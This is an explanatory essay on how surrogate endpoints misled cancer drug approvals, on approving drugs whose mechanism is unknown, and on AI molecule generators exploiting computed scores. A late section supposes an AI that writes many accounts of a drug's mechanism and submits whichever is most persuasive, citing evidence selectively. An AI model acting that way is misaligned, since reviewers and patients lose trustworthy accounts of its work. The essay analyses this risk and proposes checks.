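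With longer follow-up, the difference in deaths narrowed. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a final hazard ratio for death of 1.19 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.77). This range is compatible with a modest benefit as well as serious harm, so the trial does not prove that venetoclax shortens life overall. Median progression-free survival was still twice as long with the drug, at 23.4 months against 11.4, but with no apparent gain in overall survival. Kumar and colleagues advise against using venetoclax in the general population of such patients.

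Patients whose myeloma cells carry a genetic change called t(11;14), in which parts of two chromosomes have swapped places, may be an exception. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* reports that in BELLINI patients with this change, venetoclax extended median progression-free survival from 9.3 months to 36.8. The hazard ratio for death was 0.61, but the confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 2.32, so the case for a survival benefit even in these patients depends mostly on the surrogate, progression-free survival.

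### The PI3K inhibitors

Cancerous B cells, a type of white blood cell, need the enzyme PI3K to grow and survive. The first drug to block it, idelalisib, reached the American market in 2014. The evidence for its use in slow-growing lymphomas came from a trial of 125 patients with no control arm. Tumours shrank in 57% of patients and disappeared in 6%. Severe diarrhoea affected 13% and pneumonia 7%.

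*Targeting PI3Kδ in cancer* (2025) links the high response rates of PI3Kδ inhibitors to the way they drive B cells out of the lymph nodes and spleen, which protect the cells. A swollen lymph node will shrink if cancer cells leave it, whether or not they die. Cells that have left may be easier to kill, so the shrinkage is some evidence that the drug helps patients, but it is weaker evidence than the same shrinkage from a drug that kills cells in place.

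Four more PI3K inhibitors followed. In April 2022 the FDA told its cancer advisers about six randomised trials of such drugs in blood cancers. *Development and safety of PI3K inhibitors in cancer* reports that progression-free survival was better or possibly better in these trials, but overall survival tended to be worse, perhaps because of toxicity. This trend across six trials of related drugs is more worrying than a trend in one trial, which could be luck. Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes for Requiring Randomized Data* reports that the advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals in the class should be based on randomised data.

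By then companies had started to withdraw the drugs. AJMC's *PI3K Inhibitors Face Challenges in Hematologic Malignancies* lists the withdrawals of idelalisib for two types of lymphoma, duvelisib for one, and umbralisib for all uses. Umbralisib had been on sale for only 16 months. *Current Status of Molecularly Targeted Therapeutics in Blood Cancers* notes that copanlisib, which the FDA approved in 2017, was withdrawn in 2024 after its required trial failed to confirm a benefit.

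Yet the same kind of drug has also helped patients whose chronic lymphocytic leukaemia had returned. *Potential of small-molecule targeted drugs in combination with CAR-T cell therapy* reports that adding idelalisib to the antibody rituximab raised their median progression-free survival from 6.5 months to 20.3 and their median survival from 34.6 months to 40.6. One explanation is that these patients had more to gain, because their leukaemia would otherwise have grown within months. Holding it back can outweigh a risk of fatal infection. People with a slow lymphoma may live for years without the drug, so a fatal infection could take more time from them.

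### How common is it?

These four cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often surrogates fail. Accelerated approvals are better evidence, because the FDA requires companies to follow them up. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Of 129 approvals, 46 had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, for 20 of the 46 (43%).

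Seven of the remaining 26 drugs still had confirmatory trials under way, according to OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*. Excluding those seven, 20 of 39 drugs had shown a benefit, or about half. Some of the other 19 may help patients in ways that their trials were too small or too short to detect. But Liu and colleagues relied on published results, which may make the drugs look better than they are.

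The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 approvals (63%) to regular ones, according to Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit*. At least nine of those 29 drugs had therefore not been shown to help patients live longer or better. The agency can do this because it also accepts longer progression-free survival, itself a surrogate endpoint, as confirmation. Fewer drugs are withdrawn than lack a demonstrated benefit. Flatiron Health's *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (2023) reports 15 withdrawals among 65 cancer treatments that received accelerated approval from 2009 to 2022.

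The one-half figure covers drugs that companies chose to develop and that had already done well on a surrogate. It excludes drugs that failed early or went straight to a survival trial, so it is not the failure rate of surrogates in general.

Two results from this autumn show that, even within one disease, whether patients live longer can depend on the drug. Both trials compared a drug with a placebo in patients whose lung cancer had been surgically removed. *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC* (Kret, 2026) reports that pembrolizumab raised the median time to recurrence or death from 43.3 months to 58.7, but survival hardly differed (the hazard ratio for death was 0.98). *Tagrisso increased OS in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reports that patients with EGFR-mutated tumours who took osimertinib still had better survival after eight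 years. Some of that difference may be due to the poor later treatment of placebo patients in this trial, ADAURA. The pembrolizumab trial, in contrast, may understate the drug's benefit if many placebo patients received immunotherapy later and it worked just as well then.

### The case for surrogates

In some cancers, survival results would take most of a decade. The FDA puts median survival for newly diagnosed myeloma at seven to ten years. If companies had to prove a survival gain before selling a drug, doctors would often have moved on to a better one by the time the trial finished, and patients with a few months to live cannot wait for either drug.

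Later treatments can make a real survival gain nearly impossible to detect. Suppose a drug raises the median time to tumour growth from six months to nine, and patients live about two more years after the tumour grows. Survival rises from roughly 30 months to 33. The hazard ratio for progression is 0.67, so about 190 events are again enough. For death it is about 0.91, so the trial would need some 3,500 deaths. A smaller trial would usually find no significant survival benefit, even though the drug gives patients three extra months. But the same trial could also miss a drug that shortens survival by three months, so the difficulty of detecting a gain supports using the surrogate only if there is some other reason to think the drug is safe.

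People also defend surrogates by arguing that a shrinking tumour makes patients feel better. A column in The Hospitalist, by an oncologist and a patient advocate, lists this among the common objections to judging drugs by survival. The argument is fair when a tumour is pressing on a nerve or an airway, but a patient whose tumour shows only on a scan may notice nothing except the drug's side effects. Researchers can find out whether patients feel better by asking them.

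HIV research shows that a surrogate can be reliable, although the first candidate was not. It was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment kept their CD4 counts higher, but three years later 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited.

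Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was a much better surrogate. In a 1997 trial called ACTG 320, 1,156 patients took either two drugs or three. Adding the third drug lowered viral load much further and roughly halved the share of patients who developed AIDS or died, from 11% to 6%. Trials of other drug combinations found the same pattern, and the FDA now accepts viral load as grounds for full approval. HIV does nearly all its damage by multiplying, so a drug helps patients mostly by lowering viral load. Some early HIV drugs also caused nerve damage, which viral load does not measure, but untreated AIDS was so deadly that the benefit far outweighed this harm.

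Myeloma may now have a surrogate with similar promise. Tests for minimal residual disease can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones in the bone marrow. Several groups, including the FDA, pooled data from many trials, and in 2024 the agency's advisers agreed unanimously that a negative test could support accelerated approval. In its draft *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), the FDA prefers randomised trials that report the test early and go on to measure progression and survival. It has reason to be careful, because patients on venetoclax in the BELLINI trial had far more negative tests but also more early deaths. The FDA also says that the pooled trials did not include CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own altered immune cells, and that nobody knows whether the results apply to them.

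### Counting deaths as a safety check

The FDA's current approach is to keep surrogates but have every randomised cancer trial check for harm to survival. *Irreconcilable Differences* (Merino, Kasamon and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to recent trials in which results on early endpoints did not match results on survival, and the FDA cites it in its August 2025 draft on overall survival. Under the draft, a company whose primary endpoint is not survival should still state in advance how much harm to survival its trial will be able to rule out. It should also plan early analyses of deaths, to limit how many patients receive a dangerous drug, and keep following patients who stop the treatment. If the effect on survival remains very uncertain but a surrogate looks good, the drug may get accelerated approval instead of regular approval.

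FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would be advice, and companies could meet the legal requirements in another way.

A trial can need as many deaths to rule out harm as to prove a benefit. If a drug has no effect on survival, excluding a hazard ratio of 1.25 with a 95% confidence interval and 80% power takes about 630 deaths, the same number needed to show a benefit when the true ratio is 0.8. With the looser 90% interval that the draft also allows, about 500 are enough. BELLINI had recorded 52 deaths when its interim results alarmed the FDA. That was enough to detect a doubling of the death rate, but too few to rule out an increase of a fifth. According to the draft, some uncertainty may remain in diseases with long survival, even after years of follow-up.

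The main dispute is over crossover, which lets patients in the placebo group get the drug and can blur a survival result. The FDA wants companies to limit it, mainly to diseases where patients have few or no other options. The American Association for Cancer Research (2025) replied that crossover encourages people to enrol and that statistical methods can correct for it. The FDA holds that many of these methods depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. Both sides have a point, because a trial without crossover gives a clearer answer but fewer people may agree to join it.

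### What this implies for an AI

Nobody designed these drugs to exploit an endpoint. Their makers had biological reasons to expect them to work, and the surrogates misled them anyway.

An AI trained on these trials could learn to favor drugs that don't help patients. If a company trains it to predict which drugs will improve progression-free survival, BELLINI would be labeled a success, with a hazard ratio of 0.58. Training it on overall survival instead would correct that label, but far fewer trials have enough deaths to provide a clear label.

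A harder search for drugs that delay tumour growth can help or hurt patients, depending on how the drugs' benefit and harm are related. If a drug's toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the tumour, choosing the drugs that delay growth longest will also lengthen life on average. With the PI3K inhibitors, the two seem to be linked. Healthy cells need the same enzyme, so a dose that holds back the cancer also disturbs them, and the advisers in 2022 worried that the effective dose was close to the toxic one. Suppose each month of delay in tumour growth adds half a month of life, while the harm grows with the square of the delay. A drug that delays growth by five months might add 2.5 months of life and take away 1.25. One that delays it by 12 months would then add six and take away 7.2. An AI that maximised the delay would pick the second drug, and patients who took it would die sooner than with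 no drug.

We can't assume that the figure of one half applies to drugs that an AI finds. An AI that also predicted toxicity well might do better than human chemists have, but one that ranked millions of unfamiliar molecules by their effect on a surrogate might do much worse, because researchers validated that surrogate on other kinds of drug. The FDA's caution about CAR-T would apply to each new kind of molecule the AI proposed.

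Comparing deaths between randomised groups revealed the problem in all four cases, and would work equally well for a drug from an AI. But it can be slow. Bevacizumab kept its breast cancer approval for almost four years, and idelalisib had been on sale for over seven when companies began to withdraw its lymphoma uses. If an AI greatly increased the number of drugs that pass trials on a surrogate endpoint, doctors would prescribe many more of them during those years.

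## Does it matter if nobody knows why a treatment works?

CAST showed that the heart-rhythm drugs were killing patients, but not how they did it. A trial can likewise show that a drug lengthens life when nobody knows why. American law lets a company sell such a drug, and doctors have used several for decades.

### What the law requires

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the studies into whether the drug is safe and effective. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) does not list an unknown mechanism of action among the grounds on which the FDA may refuse an application. The listed grounds include inadequate safety tests, results that show the drug is unsafe, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that it works.

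Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label describes (quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, 1970). The definition doesn't require the experts to know how the drug works. A federal rule for older drugs (eCFR) requires a company that doesn't know how its drug works to say so on the label. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) gives the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, whose manufacturer stated on the package insert that the mechanism was unknown.

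A known mechanism can still make approval easier, because it may persuade the FDA to accept one trial where it would otherwise want two.

### Useful drugs that nobody could explain

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) points out that the mechanism of general anaesthesia is still not well understood. Anaesthetists can manage without a full theory because they see within minutes whether a patient is unconscious. It is also unclear how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) identifies only a strong candidate for its target, an enzyme that lithium inhibits.

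Knowing a mechanism is a matter of degree. Zittrain dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and its explanation to 1995, but by 1971 pharmacologists had found that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain. Later work added detail about how the drug disables the enzyme that makes them.

Knowing why a treatment works can help chemists look for a safer one, as thalidomide shows. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies before doctors recognised the cause. In the late 1990s doctors found that it also helped about a third of patients with resistant myeloma, but nobody knew why. In 2010 researchers in Japan found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. With the drug attached, cereblon marks two proteins for destruction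 that myeloma cells need. It also marks SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. Because the benefit and the harm involve different proteins, chemists have a reason to look for a related drug that spares SALL4.

### Drugs with the wrong explanation

A company can also be wrong about how its drug works. Many modern cancer drugs are meant to attack one protein that the tumour supposedly needs. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) tested whether this was true of a set of drugs, several of them already in clinical trials.

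The team used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disable the gene for each drug's supposed target protein in cancer cells. If the cells needed the protein, they should have stopped growing. If the drug killed cells by acting on that protein, it should have had no effect on cells that lacked it. But the cells grew without the proteins, and the drugs killed them as effectively as before.

According to The Hospitalist, all ten drugs killed cells that lacked the target. One of them, PAC-1, was in three clinical trials as an activator of caspase-3, an enzyme that helps cells destroy themselves. But it also killed cells without caspase-3. Much of the earlier evidence for the targets had come from RNA interference, which reduces a cell's production of a protein, and from other small molecules. Both can also affect proteins other than the intended one.

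The team also found the real target of a drug called OTS964. Its developers had intended it to block a protein called PBK. The researchers exposed cancer cells to the drug and looked for what had changed in the survivors. Every resistant line had a mutation in another protein, CDK11. When the researchers put these mutations into cells that had never been exposed to the drug, those cells became resistant too. A later study from the same laboratory, *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* (Julian, Crozier and colleagues, 2025), found that a dose of OTS964 that blocked 72% of CDK11 did not significantly block any other protein of the same type.

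Ten drugs are too few to show how many cancer drugs are wrongly explained, and cells in a dish may behave differently from a tumour in a patient. About 97% of drug-cancer pairings that reach trials never win approval, and Lin and colleagues suggest that stricter genetic checks might reduce these failures. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A drug can still work when the explanation for it is wrong. The error does most harm when a company uses the explanation to select patients, for example by enrolling only people whose tumours contain a lot of PBK.

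### Trials or mechanisms?

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement to base treatment on the best available research, rank kinds of evidence by how much doctors should trust them. They put randomised trials near the top, and the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms at the lowest level.

Reasoning from a plausible mechanism has led to bad medical advice before. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep face down, because babies lying on their backs might inhale their vomit. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, recalls that parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs.

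Observational studies can make a wrong explanation more convincing. One study compared 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with 3,437 who did not, and the women who took it seemed less likely to die of any cause except cancer. Biologists could explain the benefit, since oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats and widen blood vessels. Then a large randomised trial found that the therapy did more harm than good, at least in women over 60. Howick notes that the women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Oestrogen is unlikely to explain that difference, so it is a sign that the earlier comparisons were unfair.

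The main opposing view comes from the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson. In 2007 they proposed the Russo-Williamson thesis, which says that researchers normally have to establish both a correlation and a mechanism before they can say that a treatment causes an outcome. The correlation must remain after allowing for other factors that could produce it, and the mechanism must connect the treatment to the outcome and be able to account for the correlation. Williamson (2019) stresses in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* that researchers need to show only that a mechanism exists, and do not have to know its details.

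One of Williamson's examples is the question of whether mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But there was little evidence of any mechanism, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged that chance or bias was the more likely explanation and did not treat the link as established.

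Evidence of a mechanism can also make up for a missing trial. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to put enough oxygen into their blood. A machine can add the oxygen outside the body. Doctors understood how it worked, and early studies without randomisation suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks these trials were probably unnecessary. The hormone studies show why others might want randomised trials, though a bias would have to be very large to explain a fourfold rise in survival.

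Howick replies that doctors have accepted treatments such as anaesthesia without knowing the mechanism, and that insisting on a known mechanism can lead to deaths. In the 1840s the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic handwashing reduced deadly infections among new mothers. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because nobody had worked out that germs cause disease.

Williamson answers that good trials can themselves show that a mechanism exists. If several large, careful trials all find a big effect, and chance and bias cannot explain it, the treatment must be causing the effect by some route. Howick finds this circular, because the mechanism then adds nothing to the trial result. Howick's objection seems right when the trials are excellent, and in that case both positions lead to the same decision. They differ when trials are weak, and Williamson says that clinical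 studies alone very rarely provide good enough evidence to establish a cause.

The two also disagree about why to reject the result of a deliberately absurd trial. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and had someone pray for one of them. The people in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. Williamson would reject the result because a mechanism that works backwards in time has no place in science. Howick would reject it because of weaknesses in the trial itself. The prayer did not reduce deaths, the differences were tiny, and the researcher may have picked the favourable outcomes afterwards.

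The probability that a treatment works after a successful trial depends on such background knowledge. Success in a trial with 80% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 32. If the chance that prayer changes the past was one in a million before the trial, it is still only about one in 31,000 afterwards. An ordinary drug starts with much better odds, so a second successful trial can provide much of the evidence against luck that a known mechanism would.

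Researchers also rely on beliefs about mechanisms when they design a trial. *Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026) discusses trials that compared surgical masks with respirators, which fit the face more closely. In two of them, the researchers thought that respiratory infections spread mainly through large droplets, so they asked health workers to wear the masks only when close to patients who seemed infectious. If infections also spread through smaller particles that hang in the air, workers in both groups would have breathed them in while unmasked, and respirators would have shown little advantage. In a Beijing trial, 7.2% of staff who wore respirators throughout their shifts developed respiratory illness, compared with 17.1% of those in surgical masks, though the trial found no clear difference in confirmed viral infections. Researchers testing an unexplained drug have to make similar guesses,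 such as how long it takes to work.

### What an explanation is good for

A company that knows how a drug works can better predict what it will do in patients unlike those in the trial. Enoxaparin prevents blood clots, and its dose usually depends on the patient's weight. Aronson and colleagues explain that how fast the body clears the drug depends more on lean weight than on total weight. The difference between the two weights hardly matters in the leaner patients whom trials often enrol, but an obese patient dosed by total weight can receive too much.

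Researchers can work this out without knowing how enoxaparin prevents clots. They can often learn how the body disposes of a drug without knowing how the drug acts on the disease. The imaginary drug built up in people with weak kidneys. Even if nobody had known how it acted on tumours, a laboratory could have found that the kidneys clear it, and the company could have warned doctors.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn that people often overlook the difficulties of using a mechanism to predict whether a treatment will work in different patients. The reasoning can become circular, because the best way to confirm that a mechanism works the same way in frail patients is to study frail patients. Dalcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, shows how a plausible prediction can disappoint. It did not reduce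 heart attacks and similar events in a trial of 15,871 people. A later genetic analysis suggested that it cut such events by 39% in people with one version of a gene and raised them by 27% in people with another. But a new trial in about 6,000 people with the favourable version, reported in 2022, found no statistically significant benefit.

Mechanisms can also help researchers predict harm. Some drugs cause dangerous heart rhythms by blocking a potassium channel in the heart, so companies routinely test new drugs for this effect and drop those that have it. The test works even when nobody can explain a drug's benefit.

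The work on CDK11 shows what else researchers can learn once they know a drug's correct target. Julian and colleagues found that cancers missing one copy of a stretch of chromosome 1, which contains the gene for CDK11, are especially sensitive to drugs that block it, so a company could enrol patients with such tumours. If a tumour stops responding, doctors can check for the resistance mutations. The team also developed a new CDK11 blocker and tested it in mice engineered to show whether harm came from blocking CDK11 or from effects on other proteins. Much of it came from blocking CDK11. Chemists can redesign a drug to avoid other proteins, but redesign is much less likely to help if healthy tissue needs CDK11 itself.

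OTS964, the molecule with the wrong explanation, may still prove useful. In *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* (2026), mice with a rare kidney cancer lived a median of 46.5 days on the drug and 37 days without it (ten mice per group).

With reward hacking, knowing how a drug works is most useful for revealing that it has changed the endpoint more than the disease. Aronson and colleagues describe a possible case. Regulators approved quetiapine, originally a drug for schizophrenia, for use in depression after trials in which patients improved on standard rating scales. These scales add up scores for symptoms such as sadness, poor appetite and poor sleep. In the trials, 25% to 40% of patients on quetiapine reported sleepiness or sedation, compared with 6% on placebo. In the two trials that reported each symptom separately, sleep improved by far the most. Patients also improved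 within the first week, which is unusually fast for an antidepressant but not for a sedative.

If a trial is large enough to detect a two-point difference in the total score, a sleeping pill that improved only the sleep score, by two points, would pass as an antidepressant. This does not show that quetiapine is only a sleeping pill, and better sleep has some value for a depressed person. But doctors who knew that quetiapine was a sedative had a reason to look at the separate scores.

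This kind of check misses many drugs with misleading trial results. Biologists knew that bevacizumab blocks the growth of blood vessels, but they couldn't tell from this whether women with breast cancer would live longer on it.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, a legal scholar, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer without knowing why it is right. As with a loan, they get the benefit early and face the drawbacks later. Finding the explanation clears the debt, as happened with aspirin, but society may never find it.

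Zittrain accepts that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but is more worried about the growing number of such drugs. If doctors cannot predict how unexplained drugs will affect one another, they have to test the combinations or wait until patients are harmed. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and 100 drugs form 4,950. If an AI system produced unexplained drugs much faster than laboratories could study them, each might pass a sound trial on its own while the risk from combining them grew.

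When an AI finds a drug, researchers may not know how the drug works or why the AI chose it. Not knowing why the AI chose it matters less to patients. A laboratory can look for a drug's target by growing resistant cells, whether the drug came from an AI, a chemist or a plant. A company that knew why the AI chose a drug could check whether the choice relied on something irrelevant, but the company would still have to find out what the drug does in the body.

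Zittrain proposes keeping a collective record of where people rely on answers they cannot explain, so that researchers know which of those answers most urgently need explaining. For drugs, priority might sensibly depend on how many people take each one and what else those people take.

### When the explanation is also a target

A company might respond by requiring its AI to explain every drug it proposes, but the explanation would then become another measure that the AI could learn to satisfy. Suppose the AI writes 50 accounts of how a molecule might work and submits the one it predicts reviewers will find most convincing. That account may still be wrong, because the AI chose it for its persuasiveness.

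An AI would have plenty of published evidence to choose from. Before the recent work on CDK11, some studies had found that cancer cells need the protein, and others that it suppresses tumours. An AI could cite the first group to support a drug that blocks CDK11 and the second to support a drug that activates it. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find nothing wrong with it. People can also cite evidence selectively, and experts had accepted the mistaken targets in Lin and colleagues' study without any AI involvement.

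Ratnayake recommends keeping the explanation of a mechanism separate from the evidence for it, so that the explanation does not become a "just-so" story. Reviewers could ask the AI for a prediction that might turn out false and have an independent laboratory test it. If the drug supposedly kills cells by blocking a protein, for example, it should not kill cells that lack that protein. The result does not depend on how well the AI writes its explanation. But passing this test only shows that the drug kills cells in the expected way, and the drug may still fail to help patients.

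### An unexplained cure and an empty pass

Suppose an AI proposes a pill for advanced lung cancer, and researchers test it in 800 patients against the best existing treatment. Neither patients nor doctors know who is taking it, and almost nobody drops out. Median survival is 24 months with the pill and 12 with the existing treatment, patients on the pill report feeling better, and an independent group repeats the trial with the same result. Biologists spend years looking for what the pill acts on and do not find it.

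This is not reward hacking, because the company wanted patients to live longer and feel better, and they do. The company doesn't know how the treatment works, so it has reason to watch for rare harms and to be careful with patients unlike those in the trial, but the treatment still benefits patients.

Biologists might understand every step of how a drug lowers a tumour protein in the blood without changing the cancer. The drug would pass any trial that used the protein as its endpoint, but it would not treat the cancer, however well biologists understood its action. Their explanation helps only if someone uses it to question the endpoint.

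If 50,000 people a year would take the unexplained pill and gain a year of life each, patients would lose 500,000 years of life if approval were delayed ten years to find its mechanism. Researchers can look for the mechanism while patients take the drug. The FDA approved thalidomide for myeloma in 2006, four years before researchers identified the protein it binds to, cereblon.

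## What happens when AI designs molecules against a score, and how have they fared in patients?

An AI system that designs drugs searches for molecules that do well on a score a computer can calculate, because it cannot try every molecule on patients. Researchers then test the best molecules in the laboratory, a few in animals, and very few in people. AI-designed molecules now often do well in the laboratory, but by October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a firm that sells AI services to the drug industry.

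### From target to trial

Rentosertib is one of the few AI-designed drugs to have reached phase 3. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs for no known reason.

Developers usually begin by choosing a target, the protein the drug should act on. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI to pick TNIK, an enzyme that helps activate the cells that make scar tissue. Programs that choose targets generally rank proteins by how strongly existing data link them to a disease. The strength of that link is a proxy for whether blocking the protein would help patients. A protein may be unusually active in a scarred lung because it is part of the body's attempt at repair, in which case blocking it could do harm.

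Next, a program called a generator proposes new molecules, and another program scores them. Insilico's system generated molecules that could attach to a specific spot on TNIK and fill a deep pocket beside it, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The score typically combines a molecule's predicted fit to the target with predictions of other properties, such as whether it dissolves in water. The score leaves out anything nobody can predict well, such as which other proteins the molecule will stick to.

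Chemists then make the best candidates and run an assay, a laboratory test of whether a molecule binds to its target or changes cells in a dish. A dish has no liver to break the drug down and no immune system to attack it. Animals have both, but researchers usually have to cause the disease artificially, and scars that form in a mouse within weeks may not respond to a drug the way scars that a patient has had for years do. Insilico tested its drug on scarring in several animal organs. The company took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate ready for the final tests before human trials.

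A phase 1 trial tested the drug's safety, and how the body absorbs and clears it, in 78 healthy volunteers. None had lung scarring, so the trial could not show whether the drug treats it.

The AI had searched only for molecules that would do well on the computed score, so the animal and human tests could still catch errors in that score.

### How generators exploit a score

A generator can check its score millions of times using little computing power, so the score is the easiest step to exploit. In 2019 Philipp Renz and colleagues described several ways this can happen in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*.

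Researchers compared molecule generators using tests that gave high scores to programs that produced valid molecules resembling known drugs without copying them. Renz's team wrote a deliberately useless program, AddCarbon, which took a known molecule and inserted one carbon atom at random. Every molecule it returned counted as new. It beat four of the five proper generators on a measure of resemblance to real molecules, according to a table from the team's paper reproduced in Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*.

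The team's second experiment tested whether high-scoring molecules were likely to work. For each of three target proteins, the researchers split the known molecules into two halves. They trained a model on the first half to predict whether a molecule would act on the protein, then used three generators to search for molecules that this model scored highly. They also trained two control models that the generators did not use. One used the first half of the data with a different random starting point, and the other used the second half.

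If a molecule acts on the protein, all three models should tend to agree. But as the generators searched, the score they were maximising rose faster than both control scores. The score from the model trained on the other half sometimes stopped rising or fell. Many of the top molecules also contained reactive groups or long chains of atoms that chemists would reject on sight. Renz's team suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop improving.

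Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, doubted that the generators were to blame. They set aside a tenth of the known molecules, added close chemical relatives of these, and found that the models already gave them different scores. For the protein EGFR, even the molecules that the first model scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the model trained on the other half of the data. A generator could therefore raise the first score without exploiting the model's errors and still leave the control score low. The data were also sparse, and one set of 842 molecules included only 40 known to be active. The failure did not appear on tasks where the models' scores agreed better from the start.

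This is a strong reply on the narrow point, though Langevin and colleagues accept that generators may still exploit flaws in a score. It matters less to a company choosing which molecules to make, because if the score is unreliable for the molecules it rates highest, the company will be disappointed whether or not the generator made the problem worse. The reply does suggest a different remedy, which is to improve the data before restraining the search.

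Docking scores have a different weakness. A docking program fits a model of a molecule into a model of the target's pocket and estimates how tightly the molecule would bind. Big, greasy molecules tend to score well because they touch the protein in many places, but they also stick to many other proteins and dissolve poorly. *We Should at Least Be Able to Design Molecules That Dock Well* (2020) found that scores improved with a molecule's weight and flexibility. At that time, most generators could not produce molecules that scored as well as the top tenth of an existing database, so they were hardly good enough at searching to exploit the flaw fully.

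*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) gave a newer generator only a docking score to maximise, and the generator produced heavy, greasy molecules with excellent scores and little resemblance to usable drugs. The paper did this deliberately to show that such scores are "highly exploitable", and it advises against using one alone. In the earlier *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021), every generator reached scores well above those of any molecule in the data. Such high scores could reflect a breakthrough, but they more often result from a fault in the scoring method.

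One recent remedy is to reward a generator only for predictions that the scoring model is confident about. *Confidence is the key* (2026) tried this for peptides (short chains of amino acids) meant to pass through cell membranes. Giving partial credit for near misses produced the most successes predicted with confidence, but the fewest different valid molecules on average. The paper also warns that a generator can keep producing the same few high-reward peptides. The successes are still predictions, so a laboratory would have to test whether the peptides get through a membrane.

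### Proteins that bind their targets

Some newer experiments test large numbers of designs in the laboratory. The largest this year tested binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reports that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran design campaigns lasting one or two days each. The models chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran specialised design programs and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured binding.

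Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%). Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound, so the ranking was useful. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, says Claude beat the hit rates in all of its open design competitions. Shanehsazzadeh finds a clear advantage in only four of six, because the numbers in the other two were too small to rule out chance.

Claude ranked designs mainly by confidence scores from three structure-prediction programs for how each design would fit its target. Compared with laboratory results, this ranking separated binders from failures moderately well within a single target. It averaged 0.52 on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking would have got 0.31. Seven prediction programs that Claude had not used for its ranking did slightly better on the same designs, at 0.57. This is probably because every design had already passed the first three programs,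 so their scores were less useful for telling the remaining designs apart.

The scores were worse at predicting when every design for a target would fail. None of the 90 designs for a protein called MBP bound to it, yet their typical score was only slightly below that of designs for more successful targets. A company relying on the scores alone would have expected a fair number of the MBP designs to bind.

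An assay can also mislead. The experiment originally had a sixteenth target, but the protein clumped together and stuck to the laboratories' sensors. Counting every signal as binding would have made bad designs look good, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded all 120 designs for that target.

OpenAI announced a similar result on 24 November. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company says its models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without a specialised biology model. For the laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders. Specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates, so the test did not show that a general model could do the whole job alone.

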